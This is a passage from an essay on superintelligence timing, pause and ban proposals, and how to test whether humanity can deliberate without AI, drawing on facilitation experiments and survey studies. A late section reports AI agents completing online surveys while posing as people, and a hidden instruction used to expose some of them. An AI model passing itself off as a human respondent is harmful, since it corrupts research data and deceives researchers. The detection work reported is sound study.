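Other assumptions change the figures moderately. If people care 3 per cent less about each further year into the future, the delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years.

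Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a finished system with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do any intellectual task a person can. He therefore favours reaching AGI quickly and then slowing down. In one of his scenarios, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. If people could also speed up the work before AGI arrives, the best launch date would be about 11 months before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

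These models use a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which is too high for the near future. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because so many people are young. At a death rate of 1 per cent, his formula gives a delay of about 17 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 8 per cent instead of 19 per cent.

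A more basic objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it gives no weight to future generations. One commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another noted that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's stance all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

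Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best for humanity's whole future if they made extinction less likely. His new paper leaves out that long-term view, and he says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. His models also give success the same value whatever people decide during a delay. If people can reflect well without AI, they might use the delay to choose a better future as well as to launch AI more safely, so the models undervalue waiting.

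### Growing wiser without superintelligence

Some critics think the paper offers a false choice between a superintelligence that could solve almost any problem and a world in which people never become wiser or better coordinated. Better institutions and limited AI tools could also bring large benefits, and each gain in wisdom would make a badly judged gamble less likely.

Bostrom also thinks it might make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years if people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Fewer people would then die over those 50 years than die in ten years at present rates. He doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths so quickly, because new treatments need long trials, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

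The critics' reply matters most to people who think humanity can't choose its course without AI. Needing AI is different from needing superintelligence. AI in 2026 can already mediate between small groups and forecast events a few months ahead about as well as people can. Someone who thinks humanity needs AI to choose its course could therefore want to hold back the most powerful systems while assemblies and diplomats use weaker ones.

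Anyone who argues for developing AI quickly because humanity can't reflect and choose its course without it would have to show that only superintelligence could supply what humanity lacks. Even then, people would have to decide what the superintelligence should aim at before they had the help they supposedly need to decide well. This problem is much like Sandberg's objection to the Long Reflection, and it favours small, reversible steps.

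### Keeping options open

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years and force people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. If a century of progress took five years, 260 years' worth would occur in that time.

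In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), part of a series called *Better Futures*, MacAskill proposes ways to put off decisions that might be permanent:

- Prevent autocracy. Governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and could buy military AI from several suppliers.
- Delay the race for resources in space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could come to dominate the others without a war.
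- Make new laws and institutions temporary, so that they lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renew them.
- Slow the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

Temporary agreements have worked before. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, signed interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. MacAskill thinks this helped bring in countries other than the United States.

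Competition between countries would make it harder to slow the intelligence explosion, but MacAskill is fairly hopeful. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten the position of political leaders in both the United States and China, and each country would probably notice if the other sped up. They could match each other's restraint year by year, for example by limiting how many power stations they build. He also suggests letting one country or coalition get far enough ahead to slow down safely, but warns that this could give it too much power.

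MacAskill calls all these ideas provisional and expects that some would do harm. Temporary laws seem the safest for people who are unsure whether humanity needs AI to reflect well. If people can reflect well on their own, they can correct the laws when they expire, and if they need AI's help, they can reconsider the laws once they have it. But an expiry date does little good if the public has lost the power to refuse renewal by then.

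MacAskill also wants developers to build AI for fact-checking, forecasting and diplomacy sooner than they otherwise would. He guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much. He may be wrong, because people can easily lose skills they no longer practise.

### Waiting for public support

Others want to stop well before superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think it would almost certainly kill everyone, call for a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better AI algorithms. In Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us*, Anthony Aguirre proposes global limits that would keep AI's general ability at roughly the human level. He would let humanity go further later, but only with strong safety guarantees and after "a meaningful global dialogue". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which published Aguirre's essay, organised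 a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Such conditions make the end of a ban depend on humanity's ability to reflect. If people can deliberate worldwide, the ban gives them time and a reason to do so. If they can't, the ban might never end, or governments might end it based on a hasty opinion poll.

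Bostrom describes how a pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. The people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, so each new group of leaders may prefer to wait a few more decades. Supporters of a ban can reply that if humanity can't agree to take a risk with everyone's lives, it shouldn't take it. This is a good reply as long as the ban holds, but a humanity that can't act together may also fail to enforce one. Bostrom warns that development could then continue in secret or in the least cooperative states. The controls needed for strict enforcement could also become totalitarian.

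Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. According to Bostrom, they suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world prepare for it. These geniuses would still be humans working without AI, so one can doubt humanity's present abilities without concluding that it needs AI.

A shorter pause would demand less, because people would not have to agree on what humanity should become. A company in the lead could use its head start for extra safety work, though Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months. The United States and China could also agree to suspend their largest training runs from a set date for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres were idle.

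| Policy | If humanity can choose its course without AI | If it needs AI to do so |
|---|---|---|
| Long delay, spent on worldwide deliberation without AI | Reasonable | Gains little beyond safety research |
| Ban on superintelligence until the public has deliberated and agreed | Reasonable if states can enforce it | Reasonable only if people may use weaker AI to deliberate |
| Faster development of AI for mediation and forecasting | Useful | Essential |
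| Short pause to test AGI before wide release | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Expiry dates on major new laws and treaties | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Safeguards against AI-assisted coups | Reasonable | Reasonable |

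## What evidence would count for or against the negative answer?

Whether a long delay makes sense depends partly on the negative answer, which is far easier to refute than to prove. A single lasting success would refute it. Proving it is harder because it covers every arrangement open to people without AI, including those nobody has tried. If a treaty or a global assembly fails, that shows only that one arrangement failed in one set of circumstances.

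People can still have good grounds for claiming that something is impossible. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines in 1775, about seventy years before physicists established that energy is conserved. Inventors had tried wheels, weights, magnets and pumps for centuries, and the failure of so many different designs was good evidence that no design would work. The conservation of energy then ruled out even designs that nobody had thought of yet. The negative answer has neither kind of support so far. People have tried worldwide deliberation only a handful of times, and there are ways around the known mathematical limits on voting and control.

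Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a lasting success. Otherwise, someone who believes the negative answer can dismiss any success, such as the ozone treaty, because it concerned only one issue. A fair standard might be a worldwide procedure that settles several conflicting questions, such as energy, food and weapons, holds powerful states to the result for twenty years, and corrects at least one bad decision. Many national governments would struggle to meet that standard. Anyone who finds it too strict can propose a lower one, provided they do so before seeing the results.

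### Four meanings of "unable"

Sandberg writes that humanity "might be unable" to be autonomous on its own, but he doesn't say over what period or with which institutions. The evidence needed depends heavily on both.

| Humanity is unable | What would support this | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| With today's institutions | Governments repeatedly fail to act on widely shared judgements | Rival powers keep a costly agreement under existing rules |
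| Before AI transforms the world | Global institutions take longer to build than AI takes to arrive | People build them in time |
| Given centuries and better institutions | Many different reforms all stall at the same obstacle | Coordination keeps growing as institutions improve |
| In principle | A proof or law that also covers untried arrangements | One lasting success |

Many people could accept that humanity can't reflect on its future and choose its course with today's institutions. But this wouldn't show that humanity needs AI, because people could reform the institutions instead.

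Whether humanity can reflect and choose its course before AI transforms the world depends on how fast institutions and AI develop. Governments can sometimes move quickly. They went from the Atlantic Charter, a British and American statement of aims for the postwar world, to a working United Nations in just over four years, though they did so during a world war. People could also gain time by slowing AI down, so the claim that humanity can't do this in time might be true under one policy and false under another.

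If Sandberg is right that humanity's autonomy has increased "tremendously" in the last few centuries, that trend counts against the negative answer, though it could level off. Nobody can wait centuries to find out, but researchers could look for early signs. For example, they could check whether political bodies get worse at acting on their members' shared judgements as they grow from towns to countries to unions of countries.

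Humanity's failures are weak evidence that it is unable in principle to reflect on its future and choose its course without AI. A failed summit, for example, is evidence about today's institutions, and different ones might succeed. Showing that humanity is unable in principle would require an argument from some limit, such as human attention, that no division of labour could overcome.

### How much one failure shows

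Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how weak a single failure can be. The figures here are only illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks humanity is equally likely to be able or unable to choose its course without AI. She then watches a human-only global assembly try to change what governments do. She expects it to fail with probability 0.9 if humanity is unable and 0.7 if it is able, since most such attempts fail anyway. If it fails, the probability that humanity is unable becomes

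(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

If it succeeds, the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25

An assembly's success changes her mind much more than its failure, because success is three times as likely if humanity can choose its course without AI as it is if humanity can't. Success doesn't reduce the probability of the negative answer to zero, since an assembly might succeed on one question even if humanity could never choose its whole course.

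Twelve failures in a row would make it about 95 per cent likely that humanity can't do this without AI, but only if the failures were independent. In practice, organisers copy one another's methods and the same governments ignore the results, so twelve failures might provide little more evidence than two or three would.

She would learn more from a test that an able humanity would probably pass. Suppose governments had promised in advance to answer every recommendation, and the organisers had plenty of money and time, so that an able humanity's chance of failing fell to 0.3. Failure would then raise her probability of inability to 0.75, and success would lower it to 0.125. The 2021 Global Assembly was a weaker test because governments had made no such promise.

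### Comparing groups with and without AI

Researchers could ask groups of 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 people to deliberate on the same question, and randomly give each group AI, trained human facilitators or no help. A need for AI would look more plausible if groups without it did steadily worse as group size increased, however people organised them, while groups with AI did not. It would look less plausible if groups with human facilitators did as well as groups with AI.

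Existing experiments cover only the smallest groups. Two used a "hidden profile" task, in which each member knows only some of the facts and the group has to pool them to find the best option. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose between job candidates. Without help, 32.6 per cent of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 56.5 per cent of groups with an AI facilitator. The facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement, but had no access to the candidates' ratings.

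In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five did a similar task, choosing a city to host a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more facts but made no significant difference to their decisions. Groups chose the best city 23 per cent of the time with the AI, 30 per cent with a human facilitator and 31 per cent with no facilitator.

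The experiments differed in more than group size, so they don't show that AI helps three people but not five. In the city task, everyone's facts pointed to the same wrong choice, while the people choosing a candidate started out with different favourites. The AI in the city task was also an older model that sent a message every 90 seconds, whereas the newer one contributed only when it judged that this would help. Only an experiment that varied nothing but group size could show its effect. It should also include professional facilitators, since the human facilitators in the city task were ordinary participants.

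Both tasks had a right answer, which questions about humanity's course may not have. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) is closer in this respect, because its groups decided how to allocate money to charities. It reports that AI facilitation did not significantly change how much the groups agreed, although participants preferred having it.

Such experiments need many more people when the groups are large, because each group counts as only one observation. Córdova and colleagues had 46 groups in each of three conditions. With groups of 1,000, the same design would need 138,000 people. *Deliberate Lab* (2025) describes a platform on which researchers ran a live experiment with 1,000 people but divided them into 250 groups of four.

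Tessler and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI mediator would find common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. They think a human mediator could not combine even twenty opinions. That seems too pessimistic, and no mediator in this plan would have to combine more than ten texts at once. A hundred people could therefore mediate the tables, and some of them could go on to mediate the later stages. Alsobay and colleagues found that American facilitators typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, so a day's work would cost about $150,000 to $300,000. Running the plan once with people and once with AI would be too small a test to settle much, but it could show where the human version fails.

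### Past decisions and future treaties

Historical records are useful here because most predate language models. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell's database of environmental agreements lists more than 1,300 between three or more countries. For a 2006 book, Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn had experts code 23 sets of international environmental rules in much more detail. But both collections start from agreements that governments reached, so they are poor evidence about cases such as forests, where governments failed to agree on a binding treaty at the Rio summit in 1992.

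To include failures as well as famous successes, researchers could start from a list of problems, such as every issue the United Nations General Assembly debated in certain years, and follow each for three decades. One team could describe how people reflected and decided, leaving out names and results, so that a second team could score the descriptions on the four conditions without knowing what happened next. Otherwise, scorers who know that the ozone treaty worked may score the discussions that led to it too highly. Experts would still recognise many cases, so the blinding would be imperfect.

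The negative answer would gain support if even the best processes failed whenever powerful states had to make sacrifices. It would lose support if success depended mostly on things people can design, such as trade penalties.

Both sides could register predictions in advance, which would stop them from explaining away results they don't like. Scientists already register hypotheses before collecting data, as both hidden-profile teams did, and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus have ways to score probabilities. The treaty on marine life in the high seas, which entered into force in January 2026 and lets its members create protected areas there, would be a suitable subject. Supporters of the negative answer and their critics could each give probabilities for how much of the high seas these areas will cover by 2036, and whether fishing fleets will respect them. The exercise would be useful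 only where their forecasts differed, because a result both sides expected, such as slow progress, would not favor either.

By 2036, though, officials will probably have used AI at every stage. The outcome would then be better evidence about whether AI removes the obstacle than about what people can do without AI, as is the case with current efforts to govern AI.

### Measuring humanity's autonomy

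To say whether humanity is becoming more autonomous, researchers would need a score for each of the four conditions. The Discourse Quality Index already measures one part of shared reflection. Political scientists introduced it in 2003 to rate how well speakers in parliamentary debates justify their demands, whether they respect other groups and opposing arguments, and whether they look for compromise. Li and colleagues used an adapted version to score their online discussions.

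The index measures only what people say, so a debate could score highly without changing anything. Li and colleagues also found lower scores in groups whose members had started out on the same side, so a world that already agreed for good reasons might appear to reflect badly. The Varieties of Democracy project has experts rate how far politicians in each country give reasons and consult widely, but good discussion within each of 200 countries would not amount to shared reflection.

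Researchers could measure the remaining conditions by recording how often governments reach a joint decision on a problem, how much the decision changes what they do, and how often they correct it later. The second is the hardest to measure because it requires estimating what governments would have done without the decision.

Combining the scores raises another problem. Suppose humanity scored 0.8 for reflection, 0.5 for collective judgement, 0.1 for power to act and 0.6 for ability to revise. The average is 0.5, even though humanity can hardly act on anything it decides. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives 0.39. The United Nations switched to a geometric mean for its Human Development Index in 2010 so that a high score in one area would make up less for a low score in another. Using only the lowest score gives 0.1, which fits the idea that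 no condition can replace another but hides any progress on the other three. Publishing all four scores would be better than relying on any single number.

### Keeping AI out of the comparison

Experiments on unaided people need participants who are willing to work without AI, and they are becoming harder to find. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began a study that randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI (METR, 2026). More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The missing people and tasks were likely to be those that AI helps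 most, so METR thinks its results understate the benefit.

The same could happen with deliberation, since people who agree to spend a weekend arguing without AI may be unusually good at it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and tasks that the researchers choose. The organizers of an assembly could do both by choosing the question themselves and supervising a short meeting.

People may also use AI secretly. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans through Prolific and Mechanical Turk, two websites that pay people for online tasks. They recorded keystrokes and flagged anyone who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every written answer, or who admitted using AI. In the basic survey, they flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. They couldn't be certain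 that the flagged participants had used AI, but answers to odd questions gave further clues. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, six of them Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist.

Preventing AI use proved difficult. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5 per cent of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4 per cent gave careless or irrelevant answers. On Prolific, they detected AI use by none of the 50 people they asked to avoid it and four of the 50 they didn't ask, but a difference that small could easily be chance. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, warns that asking people not to use AI can give them the idea of using it. Of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, 44 said they had seen some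 written by AI. Alsobay and colleagues stopped participants from copying their briefing, partly to keep it out of other chatbots, but people could still have retyped it.

Some AI systems can complete a whole survey by themselves. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine such agents take the same survey 40 times each. No single check reliably caught all nine. One hidden instruction exposed five agents every time but never exposed the other four. Written answers were the best way to tell agents from people. Three of the agents ran on freely available software and cost nothing beyond the computer and electricity.

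Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a convincing account on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of them works for Prolific, which runs such a platform, and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Rilla and colleagues also report that estimates of the number of AI agents remain low on most platforms. For studies of deliberation, real people who quietly ask a chatbot what to say are probably the bigger problem.

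That problem grows with the size of the group. If each person had an independent 8 per cent chance of secretly using AI, there would be at least one user in 22 per cent of groups of three, 57 per cent of groups of ten and nearly every group of 100. Secret use would hide some of the difference between the "human-only" groups and the groups with AI.

Organisers could prevent most secret AI use by holding meetings in person, with printed briefings, human interpreters and no phones. They couldn't undo what members had already learned from chatbots, and they would struggle to find expert witnesses who had never used one. Governments will be even harder to study, because once ministries use AI to draft laws and prepare for negotiations, hardly any new treaty will count as unaided.

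Córdova and colleagues warn that groups used to AI facilitation could become worse at organising themselves. If a human-only assembly failed in 2040, it might be because people had lost skills they had in 2026. So it would make sense to run the human-only half of large comparisons soon, even if the AI half had to wait for money or better models. Running the halves in different years would make the comparison less reliable, but researchers could partly correct for this by running a small AI group alongside the first half and a small human-only group alongside the second.
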